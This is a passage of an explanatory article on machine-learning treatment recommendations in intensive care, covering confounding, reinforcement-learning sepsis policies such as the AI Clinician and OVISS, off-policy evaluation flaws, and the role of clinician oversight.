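# Machine-learning treatment recommendations as one input to clinicians' decisions

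## Treatment-effect estimates and the role of the clinician

Hospitals keep electronic records of each patient's diagnoses, laboratory results, drugs, doses and survival. Machine-learning models trained on these records can estimate how a treatment would change the outcome for patients like the one being treated. Some models turn the estimate into a recommendation, such as a drug dose, a volume of fluid or a ventilator setting. Much of this research concerns intensive care, where staff monitor patients around the clock and revise treatment every few hours. Researchers, doctors and regulators disagree about how far these estimates and recommendations should shape a clinician's decision, and whether they should ever replace it. The answer depends partly on how good the estimates are and partly on questions that better estimates would not settle, such as how much risk a patient will accept.

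### Forecasts and effects

A prognostic model predicts what will happen to a patient under usual care. An accurate estimate that a patient's risk of death is 80% may still not help a clinician choose a drug, because the drug might lower that risk to 60%, raise it or leave it unchanged. The review *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases* makes this point about neurology, where most available models are prognostic. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) contrasts treating everyone whose predicted risk passes a threshold with treating everyone whom the treatment would help enough. These rules can select different patients. Under the risk rule, a patient with an 80% risk of death qualifies for treatment even if no drug can help.

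Better forecasting does not close this gap, as a worked example in *2-Step Agent* (2026) shows. The outcome, where higher is better, equals the patient's baseline plus the dose, measured from a reference level, times the effect of each unit. For a patient with a baseline of 1, a perfectly calibrated model forecasts 2. The extra point means that the treatment helps if doctors in the past gave an average of one unit more than the reference, but that it harms if they gave one unit less. A reader who does not know past practice therefore cannot tell from the forecast whether the treatment helps or harms.

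A related failure occurs when a model uses measurements taken after the treatment decision. Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues (2023), in *Causal thinking for decision making on EHR*, trained a model to predict death within 28 days among intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With all the measurements from the first 24 hours, it scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.75 with only the measurements taken before staff gave resuscitation fluids, when a doctor would need the prediction.

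What a clinician needs for choosing a treatment is the individualized treatment effect:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Y is the outcome, 1 if the patient dies and 0 if they survive. Y(1) is the outcome a patient would have with the treatment, and Y(0) is the outcome the same patient would have without it. X stands for the characteristics in the record, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory values, and x stands for this patient's values. E is the average, and the bar restricts it to patients who share those values. A result of −0.10 means ten fewer deaths for every hundred such patients who get the treatment.

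The word "individualized" slightly overstates what the formula gives, which is an average over people with matching records. Statisticians call this the conditional average treatment effect. Two patients with identical records may still respond in opposite ways. A patient either gets the treatment or does not, so nobody observes both Y(1) and Y(0) for one person, and *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects* calls a single person's own effect "fundamentally non-identifiable".

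Even so, it can show differences between patients that an overall average does not. *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry* describes research on suicidal patients in emergency departments. Many observational studies and two small experiments found that hospital admission had no average effect on later suicidal behavior, but a later observational study found that admission helped one group of patients and harmed another. Sometimes there is little difference to find. *Differentiated effect of hypothermia versus normothermia after cardiac arrest by neurological status* reports individualized estimates from two trials of cooling after cardiac arrest. The estimated differences in six-month mortality ranged from 0.02 to 0.9 percentage points in one trial and from 1.1 to 2.2 in the other, and the margin of error included zero for every patient. A doctor would learn nothing from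 these individual estimates beyond what the trial averages already showed.

### Confounding

Doctors give treatments to the patients who seem to need them, so ordinary medical records can mislead about how well a treatment works. For example, among 100 severely ill and 100 mildly ill patients, doctors might give a drug mostly to the severely ill.

| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
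| Severe | 40 of 80 die (50%) | 12 of 20 die (60%) |
| Mild | 2 of 20 die (10%) | 12 of 80 die (15%) |
| All | 42 of 100 die (42%) | 24 of 100 die (24%) |

The drug lowers mortality by 10 percentage points among severely ill patients and 5 among mildly ill patients. But crude mortality is 42% with the drug and 24% without it, because four-fifths of the patients who got it were severely ill.

If the record includes severity, a model can compare treated and untreated patients who were equally ill. Giving the drug to all 200 patients would lead to 50 deaths among the severe and 10 among the mild, or 30% overall. Withholding it from all of them would lead to 60 and 15, or 37.5%. If nobody recorded severity, the model has only the bottom row to learn from. It will estimate that the drug raises the risk of death by 18 points, and a recommendation based on that estimate would withhold the drug from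 everyone. Deaths would rise from the actual 66 to 75, whereas giving everyone the drug would have reduced them to 60. With two million patients and the same kind of data, the model would still arrive at 18 points, but with a narrower margin of error.

Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues (2025), in *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making*, found this pattern in real patients with sepsis. They compared 3,559 people who received albumin, a blood protein, together with salt solutions in their first day of intensive care with 14,862 who received only salt solutions. The albumin patients were sicker, with 80.2% on vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels), against 41.7% of the others. Pooled randomized trials had already found no clear effect of albumin on 28-day mortality, so the team could check their estimates against that result. The estimates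 had a sizeable bias when the team adjusted only for social and demographic variables, or when they left out laboratory measurements. With the full set of confounders, the estimate matched the trials. Omitting the other drugs patients had received from the set of confounders made almost no difference.

That is encouraging, but the team knew from the trials that its adjustment had worked, and a treatment without trials lacks that check. Doutreligne and colleagues list the conditions for any such estimate: among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment must be as good as random, and some patients must have received each option; the treatment must be the same for everyone who receives it; and one patient's treatment must not affect another patient. Only the requirement that some patients received each option can be tested in the data.

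The albumin patients come from MIMIC, a public database that researchers use to train many treatment models. Version IV covers more than 60,000 intensive-care patients at one academic hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, between 2008 and 2019. It includes vital signs, laboratory measurements, medications and deaths up to a year after discharge, and a companion dataset contains the discharge summaries. eICU, the other database that recurs in this research, has similar data on about 200,000 intensive-care stays at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Most patients in both databases are white, and neither database includes what doctors noticed at the bedside but did not write down.

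### Learning and testing a sequence of treatments

Deciding whether to give a single drug is the simple case. In intensive care, each dose changes the patient's condition before the next one, and researchers use reinforcement learning for such sequences of decisions. *DeepEN* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to tube feeding. Every four hours, the model receives the patient's state, described by 102 variables such as weight, urine output and blood sodium. It then selects an action, which is one of 51 combinations of calories, protein and water. The reward is +15 if the patient survives and −15 if the patient dies, with smaller amounts during treatment for keeping glucose, phosphate and sodium near their targets. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and training searches for the one with the highest expected total reward.

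The algorithm keeps an estimate, written Q(s, a), of the total future reward after action a in state s. It revises that estimate by adding the immediate reward to the highest estimate for any action in the next state, so survival or death at the end of the stay gradually affects the estimates for earlier decisions. With a fixed set of records, the highest estimate often belongs to an action that doctors hardly ever took in that state, which makes the estimate mostly guesswork. Tan and colleagues add a penalty that lowers the estimates for such actions.

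The policy depends on the reward that people choose. When the DeepEN team varied the weight of the blood-chemistry rewards, estimated mortality under the resulting policies ranged from 18.8% to 22.1%, compared with 22.8% for the doctors. Most of the apparent gain therefore appeared only at some weights. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, trained several sepsis policies with the same algorithm but different rewards. The policy trained on a reward derived from discharge summaries did about as well on mortality as the one rewarded for survival alone, but closer agreement with the discharge-summary policy was associated with lower doses of fluid and vasopressors.

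Nobody can try an unproven policy on patients just to see how they fare. Developers turn to off-policy evaluation, which estimates the result from patients whom doctors treated in their own way. A common method is weighted importance sampling, which *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets out step by step. For each decision, divide the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action by the probability that doctors would choose it. Multiply these ratios over the whole stay to get the patient's weight, w. The estimate is then the weighted average of the patients' outcomes, G:

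(w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … )

Three invented patients with two decisions each are enough to show the weakness.

| Patient | Doctors' probability, each decision | New policy's probability | Ratio | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 81 | Survived (1) |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Died (0) |
| C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Died (0) |

The estimated survival under the new policy is 81 / 82.25, or 98%. If patient A had died, the estimate would be zero. Statisticians measure this dependence on a single patient with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 1.03, so the three patients provide about as much information as one.

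Real evaluations can rest on just as little data. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, tested policies on 500 held-out MIMIC patients. The effective sample size was 1.0 for a policy modelled on the AI Clinician, a well-known sepsis system from 2018, and 1.9 for their own policy. Even a model trained only to imitate doctors reached only about 2.5, because small departures from the doctors' behaviour at each decision multiply over a stay. Cutting the stay into shorter steps makes this worse, as *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) notes. If a policy always picks a single action, every patient whose doctors did something else even once gets a weight of zero. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) judged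 all estimators that weight patients this way unreliable for sepsis. The AI Clinician's developers, replying to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), called off-policy evaluation "a very difficult problem".

One remedy is to add a model that predicts outcomes directly. Pei and colleagues did this and got conflicting results for the AI Clinician-style policy. On a scale where death counts as −1 and survival as +1, the policy scored far below doctors when the estimate combined weights and predictions (−0.52 against 0.67), but slightly above them when it used predictions alone (0.65 against 0.57). Their own policy scored higher than doctors on both estimates. That agreement is only weak evidence for their policy, because the effective sample size was 1.9 and both estimates use the same predictions.

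Confounding can also enter through the reward. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated policies for anti-clotting drugs in 44,894 Korean stroke patients, using predicted outcomes instead of weights. One policy seemed to beat physicians by 0.0101 on the reward scale (p = 0.0002). But the reward included disability three months later, which depends heavily on the initial severity of the stroke. When Rhee subtracted the part of the reward predicted by patients' initial condition, the gain shrank to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). The subtraction may also remove up to about a quarter of any true benefit, and these hospitals followed guidelines so closely that a policy had little room to improve on them. Neither caveat makes the original estimate reliable, despite its low p-value.

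### Who decides

Software can have three degrees of authority over a treatment. At the lowest, it gives the clinician information, such as the estimated mortality with and without a drug, and the clinician decides what to do. The drawback is that the clinician may not use the estimate. *A Causal Inference Approach for Evaluating Diagnostic Tests and AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that information that predicts who will benefit has no practical value if clinicians would have chosen the same treatments without it.

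At the middle degree, the software proposes a treatment and a clinician approves it, an arrangement engineers call "clinician in the loop". The system of Pei and colleagues returns a dose and a written rationale for a clinician to review. In their illustration of how review might go, a reviewer cuts the proposed fluid from the highest level to the lowest non-zero one because the patient has stable blood pressure and has already received a good deal of fluid. No clinicians took part in the evaluation. A separate language model writes the rationale after the system has fixed the dose, so even a persuasive rationale is little evidence of how the system arrived at that dose.

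At the highest degree of automation, the software acts, and the clinician sets limits beforehand or reviews the result afterwards. Software that only proposes treatments can come close to this, because each proposal serves as a default, and a busy clinician who accepts every one has effectively handed over the decision. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, makes this more likely.

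Developers often state in their papers that clinicians remain responsible for treatment decisions. In DeepEN's ethical statement, Tan and colleagues write that "the ultimate responsibility for treatment decisions remains with the clinician". The 2026 sepsis paper similarly keeps treatment decisions "under clinician oversight and responsibility". Both papers come from the same research group, so they count as one source, although the group describes this arrangement as customary in earlier work on sepsis. No clinician used either system on a patient in these studies, so the statements describe only an intention. That intention is in tension with DeepEN's estimates, which imply about 40 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients than under the doctors who are meant to make the final decisions.

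### The claims on each side

The position that a model's output should be one input to a clinician's decision combines five claims, which can hold or fail separately.

Confounding, limited data or a poorly chosen reward can each produce an estimate that looks certain but is wrong. That alone is not a reason to prefer the clinician's judgment, which is also based on past patients. A doctor who concludes that the drug in the first table is harmful because they remember patients on it dying more often is making the same mistake as the model, but with a smaller sample.

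The record omits relevant facts. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* gives the decision maker's own assessment of a person as an example of something that guides treatment but is not recorded in the data. Such an omission distorts the estimate of the treatment's effect for everyone and leaves the current patient misdescribed. A clinician at the bedside can readily correct only the description. A clinician who sees that a patient is severely ill cannot tell from this that the drug cuts the risk of death from 60% to 50%, or that the software's 18-point warning arose because nobody had recorded severity.

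Whether to treat depends on values. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) discusses a trial in which 49% of patients recovered with treatment and 21% without it, a gain of 28 points. Those averages cannot rule out that as many as 21 in 100 patients would recover only if left untreated. People who accept the same data can therefore choose differently, since subtracting this possible harm once from the average gain favors treatment (28 − 21 = 7), while subtracting it twice does not (28 − 42 = −14). Critics object that this way of counting measures harm relative to withholding treatment, but that is also a dispute about values. The role of values is at least as strong a reason to give the patient a say as to give the clinician one.

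One reason for a clinician to make the final decision is that someone must answer for it. Patients and families can ask a clinician for reasons, and courts and licensing boards can hold a clinician to account. This reason would hold even if the software were more accurate than the clinician. It is weaker when the clinician cannot check the software's advice, because the clinician's responsibility is then only formal, and a hospital or manufacturer might bear it just as well.

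The claim that a clinician can catch errors is the easiest of the five to test by experiment. It matters because a wrong estimate or a missing fact is a reason for human review only if the reviewer notices it.

An equally strong counterargument is that a clinician who overrides a better estimate harms patients. If DeepEN's figures were right, keeping doctors' present practice would result in those 40 additional deaths per 1,000 patients. The figures are uncertain, however. Tan and colleagues grouped past patients by estimated future reward, calculated mortality in each group, and used the mortality at the reward level they estimated for their policy. But past patients with high estimates were partly just healthier. The counterargument still holds without this example. Staff can enter missing facts into the record, and patients can state their priorities and have the software weigh outcomes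 accordingly. An institution can accept liability, and having a human responsible does not help a patient who dies after a well-meant override.

The effect of overrides on patients depends on which recommendations the clinician overrides. Suppose that software picks the better of two treatments for 90 patients in 100, and that a clinician overrides it for 20 of them. If the clinician chooses those 20 at random, on average 18 overrides replace the better treatment with the worse one and 2 correct an error, which leaves 74 patients with the better treatment. To match the software's 90, the clinician would have to catch all ten of its errors within those 20 overrides. This count treats all errors as equally harmful, but preventing one lethal dose can make up for many slightly inferior choices.

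## The AI Clinician: fluids and vasopressors in sepsis

To count good and bad overrides, someone must know which treatment was better. Doctors often do not know this for fluids and vasopressors in sepsis. Sepsis can lower blood pressure until organs fail. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids, which refill the circulation, and with vasopressors. Too little treatment leaves organs short of blood, but excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and raising blood pressure too far can cause bleeding or a stroke. Guidelines give only general advice, and practice varies widely.

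Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) applied reinforcement learning to hospital records to try to find the best doses for each patient in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They called the system the AI Clinician and presented it as a source of suggestions for physicians. Aldo Faisal, one of its senior developers, described a more ambitious version in IEEE Spectrum's *“AI Clinician” Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis*. In theory, the software could control the pumps that deliver fluids and drugs, "relentlessly watching over you", although a human would oversee it, according to the article.

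### From hospital records to a dose

The team trained the system on 17,083 admissions of adults with sepsis in MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database. For the final test they used 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive-care units in eRI, a US database belonging to the manufacturer Philips. They excluded another 331 eRI units because these had recorded fluids and vasopressors too sparsely. They also excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer aiming for survival.

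The team took up to 72 hours of data from around the onset of sepsis for each patient and divided it into four-hour steps. Each step had 48 variables, including age, vital signs, laboratory values and the treatment given. If staff had measured the heart rate several times during a step, the team kept only the average. A clustering algorithm then grouped steps with similar values into 750 states. Two more states represented discharge and death.

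An action combines one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels, which makes 25 possible actions. The team converted all vasopressors to equivalent doses of norepinephrine, in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

| Level | Fluid over four hours (mL) | Highest vasopressor dose (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
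| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | more than 530 | more than 0.45 |

For every state and action, the team counted where patients were four hours later. If 100 patients in one state received the same action and 30 of them moved to a particular healthier state, the estimated probability of that move was 0.3. The team discarded any move that occurred fewer than five times, so that the policy would not depend on treatments doctors had hardly ever tried. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The value V of a state s under the best policy then satisfies

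V(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s′) + 0.99 V(s′)]

Here T is the estimated probability of moving to state s′ after action a, and R is the reward on arrival. The sum covers all possible next states, and the factor 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. The algorithm starts with a random policy and calculates the value of every state under it. It then assigns each state the action with the highest expected value, and repeats both steps until no action changes.

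The team ran this process 500 times with different samples of the Boston data, scored each policy on the remaining patients by weighted importance sampling, and kept the policy with the best lower confidence bound. Picking the best of 500 noisy scores favors a policy that scored well by chance, so the chosen policy's results on the second database matter. There, the doctors scored 56.9 and the AI Clinician scored 84.5, on a scale from −100 to +100.

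A score of 84.5 is possible only if about 8% of patients or fewer die, and 16.4% of the eRI patients died in hospital. The estimate therefore implies that the policy would at least halve mortality. Komorowski and colleagues themselves noted that 10 to 15 years of attempts at new sepsis treatments had failed to reduce deaths, so a gain of that size is a reason to look closely at the test. One flaw, which the team acknowledged, is that the system had some laboratory results earlier than doctors would have.

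### Lower mortality where doses matched

Among the eRI patients, mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses were close to the AI Clinician's, and it rose as the doses diverged in either direction. This finding, the paper's most quotable, did not depend on importance sampling. Wighton reported it in Imperial College London's announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, and added that the system had matched or beaten the doctors' decisions 98% of the time. However, no doctor in the data had seen a recommendation, and patients whose doses happened to match the software's may differ from the rest.

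In the published figures, doctors' vasopressor doses were close to the AI Clinician's recommendation 58% of the time, but patients were on vasopressors only 17% of the time. So at least 41 of those 58 percentage points, or about 70% of the matches, must come from times when the doctor gave no vasopressor. Patients who need no vasopressor are usually less ill and more likely to survive whatever a model recommends.

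An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the doses make no difference to any patient's outcome, and doctors agree with the software for 90% of mildly ill patients but only 40% of severely ill ones.

| | Doses matched | Doses differed |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 36 of 720 die (5%) | 4 of 80 die (5%) |
| Severely ill | 40 of 80 die (50%) | 60 of 120 die (50%) |
| All | 76 of 800 die (9.5%) | 64 of 200 die (32%) |

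Mortality is more than three times as high where the doses differed, even though following the software would save nobody. Confounding can also make mortality rise with the size of the gap, because very ill patients get large doses, which can differ more from the software's recommendations.

The measure of agreement is also flawed, because the team averaged the difference in doses over each patient's stay. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, the developers concede that a patient who first received a liter too much fluid and later a liter too little would count as a perfect match. They also added up the differences regardless of direction, and wrote that the result "gives a different picture".

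### The dispute over the learned policy

The developers wrote that reply to *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), in which Jeter, Josef and colleagues rebuilt the system from its published description because the code was not yet available. The rebuilt version used 5,366 MIMIC patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, and steps of one hour instead of four. Its best policy also did better than the doctors, with an estimated mortality of about 30% against an actual 40%.

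Jeter and colleagues then plotted the policy's recommendations for a single patient. For much of a 15-hour stretch, the patient's mean arterial pressure, the average pressure over a heartbeat, was below the recommended 65 mm Hg, and the policy proposed neither fluid nor vasopressor. The developers objected that this was one hand-picked patient and a different model. They added that the patient's own doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, so the case was probably unusual. These objections are fair, and Jeter's patients were also much sicker than the original ones. Still, the plot shows that the method can produce a policy that scores well overall but makes recommendations many doctors would find alarming.

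A more damaging criticism is that, in most of the original paper's 500 models, a policy of giving nobody any fluid or vasopressor scored higher than the doctors' treatment. This happened because weighted importance sampling scores a no-treatment policy mainly on patients who needed no treatment.

The developers accept this explanation for the no-treatment policy but deny that it applies to the AI Clinician. They argue that if the test had pushed the system toward healthy, untreated patients, the system would mostly have recommended no drugs, whereas it recommended vasopressors more often than doctors gave them. This is a good answer to the charge that the system scores well by withholding treatment, but the scoring method remains in doubt. A method that can rank no treatment above intensive care can overrate other policies for the same reason.

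The policy comes from the counts of patients' moves between states, and importance sampling only helped choose among the 500 candidates. Jeter and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they also suggest that importance sampling taught the policy to avoid treating the sickest patients. But the counts could have had that effect if severity that the 48 variables miss made high doses look deadly.

To show that the counts were accurate, the developers used them to simulate 2.5 million patient stays. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, and actual mortality was 22.5%. But the simulated patients received the doctors' usual treatments, so the close agreement is not evidence that the model would correctly predict the results of different treatments. The developers also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, almost a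 third, the system recommends an action that doctors chose at most 5% of the time.

The two teams also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted it to include short-term goals such as adequate blood pressure, because without them the system might never learn what vasopressors are for. The developers replied that treatments improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels have sometimes led to worse survival in trials, and that survival is what patients care about. The developers have the better case here, although a reward only at the end gives the algorithm much less to learn from.

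### Four-hour steps

Blood pressure can collapse and recover within minutes of a change in vasopressor dose. Jeter and colleagues point out that if the collapse and recovery both fall within one four-hour step, the record may show a normal average pressure alongside a vasopressor, and the system may learn to recommend the drug for patients with normal pressure. The developers agreed that four hours was "quite coarse" and called it a compromise with the available data.

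Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how such time steps affect data from intensive-care patients on insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV. Researchers often pair each treatment with measurements from the previous step to keep a model from using measurements taken after the treatment. Suppose a patient's blood sugar jumps at one o'clock and a nurse raises the insulin at half past one. If both events fall in the same step, the processed record shows the insulin increase before the jump, as though the insulin had caused it. This reversal affected more than 70% of the paired glucose readings and insulin changes that fell within the same step.

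To test whether this harms treatment, the team ran a trial on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. They used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies before human trials. A simulated clinician first treated the patients at irregular intervals. The team trained three learning algorithms on these records, either in their original form or resampled to intervals of ten minutes, two hours or four hours, and then used the learned policies to treat the virtual patients.

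Every policy trained on four-hour steps did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original records. Only policies trained on the original records consistently kept blood sugar in the safe range for longer and also reduced the number of episodes that ended early in an extreme high or low. The usual retrospective evaluation predicted that policies trained on two-hour and four-hour steps would achieve results 1.5 to 3 times better than the clinician's, but they only equaled the clinician or did worse.

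The patients were simulated diabetics, and the timing of decisions did not depend on how ill they were, whereas in a hospital it would. The algorithms also differed from the AI Clinician's. The trial therefore cannot show that the AI Clinician would harm patients with sepsis, but it shows how a harmful policy could pass the kind of test the AI Clinician passed. Few developers would have found out that their policy was harmful, because Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 medical reinforcement-learning studies and found that 43 used resampled data and only three tested their policy prospectively in people.

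One possible remedy is to use shorter time steps. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* reports the best and most stable results overall with steps of one or two hours, but those results come from off-policy evaluation, which is less reliable with shorter steps.

### The developers' safety study

Three of the original developers worked on a safety study, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022). With clinical experts' help, the team defined four hazards, two of undertreatment and two of overtreatment, and counted how often doctors in the MIMIC data had treated patients in each of these ways. The team used central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to whether a patient needed fluid.

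| Patient's condition | Choice labelled unsafe | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Arterial pressure below 55 mm Hg | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) |
| Arterial pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Arterial pressure of 55 or less, low venous pressure | No fluid | 356 of 661 (53.8%) |
| Arterial pressure of 75 or more, high venous pressure, over 10 liters of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

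In total, doctors made an unsafe choice at 21,489 of 984,269 data points, and the original AI Clinician did so at 20,079. The system did better than doctors on three hazards, with no significant difference on withholding fluid when both pressures were low. The team then retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each unsafe choice, which reduced its total to 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors made.

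This is a more systematic answer to Jeter's single patient, and it favors the software. But the software still often left low blood pressure untreated. Even if it had matched the doctors' counts for maximum doses and withheld fluid from all 661 patients in the third row, at least 12,915 of its 20,079 unsafe choices would fall in the first row. The original AI Clinician therefore proposed little or no treatment at at least 44% of the points where arterial pressure was below 55. That is better than the doctors' 53.7%, but strange for a system that generally tends to recommend more vasopressor.

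One possible explanation is that the label is too crude. Doctors left low pressure untreated more often in patients who were otherwise relatively well, and Festor and colleagues suggest that some did so on purpose. They also think that some dying patients remained in the data despite efforts to exclude them, and note that a patient with bleeding around the brain may need unusually high pressure. In such cases a sound decision counts as an error because the record doesn't include the reason for it. The comparison with doctors is therefore weaker evidence than the reduction from retraining, which applies the same labels to two versions of the software, though neither comparison measures whether patients survived.

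Festor and colleagues also ran an off-policy evaluation, which scored the original policy at 99.5, the retrained one at 90 and the doctors at 0. If the scale is the same as in 2018, these scores mean that almost no patients would die under the original policy and about half would die under the doctors' care. In the 2018 Boston cohort, 18.9% of patients died within 90 days. The scores are too far from reality to support the claim that the safety penalties reduced performance only slightly.

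### Evaluations in London hospitals

The developers said from the start that the AI Clinician needed testing in real time, and in 2019 they described it as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. The first hospital evaluation, XP1, is listed in a trial registry as Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*. It took place at two London hospital trusts in shadow mode, meaning that the software produced recommendations but the doctors treating the patients did not see them.

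Other intensive-care doctors, who were off duty, reviewed the cases from batches of records. Each was to write down a dose, look at the AI Clinician's dose, and then write down a dose again. They would also rate the software's dose on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". Such a study can reveal technical failures and recommendations that experienced doctors consider dangerous, but it cannot show whether patients would do better on the recommended doses, since nobody receives them. According to the registration, the system could reduce deaths by an estimated 10% in relative terms, far less than the halving implied by the 2018 score.

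A second study, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, was to run the software in real time on bedside computers in four intensive-care units. According to its registration, XP1 allowed the team to check the algorithm's safety in British patients, but the registration includes no figures. The college last updated the entry in February 2023, when it planned to finish the study that June, and one copy of the entry now lists the study's status as unknown. Neither study's registration contains results. There appears to be no published report of a patient who received a dose because the AI Clinician recommended it.

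### A randomized trial of less fluid and earlier vasopressors

Without a trial of the system itself, the closest evidence comes from trials of the strategy it tends to favor. On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid than doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors for eRI patients 30% of the time, while doctors gave them 17% of the time. In 2019 the developers cited a randomized trial in which earlier vasopressors improved control of shock, but that is a short-term measure of the kind they had warned against in their dispute with Jeter.

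*Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026) reports ARISE FLUIDS, a larger trial with an outcome that matters more to patients. It randomized 1,000 adults who arrived at emergency departments in septic shock, the form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure. For 6 to 24 hours, one group received restricted fluids and early vasopressors, and the other received more fluid and later vasopressors. In the first day, the early-vasopressor group received about 1.1 liters less fluid, and its share of patients on vasopressors was 18.9 percentage points higher.

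Patients in both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital (95% confidence interval for the difference: −2.7 to 2.7 days). Fluid in the lungs was less common in the vasopressor group (0.6% against 5.0%). Two intensive-care doctors who commented on the trial for McMaster University pointed out that more patients died in the vasopressor group. The difference was not statistically significant, and one of the doctors considered the trial too small to detect even a large effect on mortality.

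The ARISE FLUIDS trial is evidence against one explanation of the AI Clinician's high score, that doctors generally give too much fluid and too little vasopressor. If that were the main reason, a shift toward less fluid and more vasopressor should have helped the average patient in the trial. The comparison is imperfect because the AI Clinician also covers patients without shock and makes recommendations beyond the first day.

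The trial provides much less evidence about whether the system can pick the right patients for each treatment. For example, 1,000 patients might belong to two equally common types that doctors cannot tell apart, with early vasopressors lowering mortality from 30% to 20% in one type and raising it from 20% to 30% in the other. A trial would find 25% mortality with either strategy. A policy that gave every patient the better treatment would reduce mortality to 20%, or 50 fewer deaths than with either strategy, while a policy that gave every patient the worse treatment would raise it to 30%, or 50 more. The trial result would be the same whichever policy the system followed, and also if the treatments worked equally well for everyone, which would leave nothing to individualize.

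Data from such a trial could still provide a partial test. Researchers could compare patients randomized to early vasopressors with those randomized to more fluid, looking only at patients for whom the AI Clinician would have favored early vasopressors. Because treatment was randomized, severity would not distort the comparison as it does in the 2018 mortality curve. But this would test only two broad strategies at the start of care, whereas the AI Clinician chooses among 25 combinations every four hours. Testing the whole policy would require randomizing patients, or entire intensive-care units, to care with or without its advice. XP2 was supposed to prepare for a trial of that kind.

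## The vasopressin rule: a model that disagrees with most doctors

A model that makes one yes-or-no decision is easier to examine than one that picks among 25 dose combinations. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS, 2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues trained such a model to decide when to start vasopressin, a hormone doctors add when norepinephrine alone does not keep blood pressure up. Guidelines recommend vasopressin as the second drug but do not specify the norepinephrine dose at which to add it. A commentary from ESICM, the European intensive-care society, also titled *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), notes that two large randomized trials, VASST and VANISH, found that vasopressin did not improve survival. The hope behind OVISS is that the drug helps if the right patients get it at the right time.

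### A reward made of points

The team trained the model on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, all in septic shock and already on norepinephrine. The team used up to 120 hours of each stay, divided into one-hour steps. Every hour, the model receives fixed characteristics, such as age and weight, and 14 changing measurements. The measurements include blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when organs get too little oxygen) and the SOFA score, which grades the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 24. The model then recommends whether to start vasopressin, but not what dose to give or when to stop.

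The reward mixes death with signs of recovery. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on a website about intensive-care research, lists the points.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Death, counted in the final hour | −20 |
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| Lower SOFA score over the next six hours | +3 |
| Lower lactate over the next six hours | +1 |
| Mean arterial pressure rises from below 65 mm Hg to at least 65 over the next four hours | +1 |
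| Lower norepinephrine dose over the next four hours | +1 |

These numbers determine how much of one outcome makes up for another. In an example from The Bottom Line, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours earns 24 points for survival, the same total as a patient who dies there after 44 hours (44 − 20). The SOFA points may carry more weight than they seem to. If the model receives them in every hour for which the score is lower six hours later, one lasting improvement earns 3 points six times, or 18 points, nearly as many as the 20 deducted for a death.

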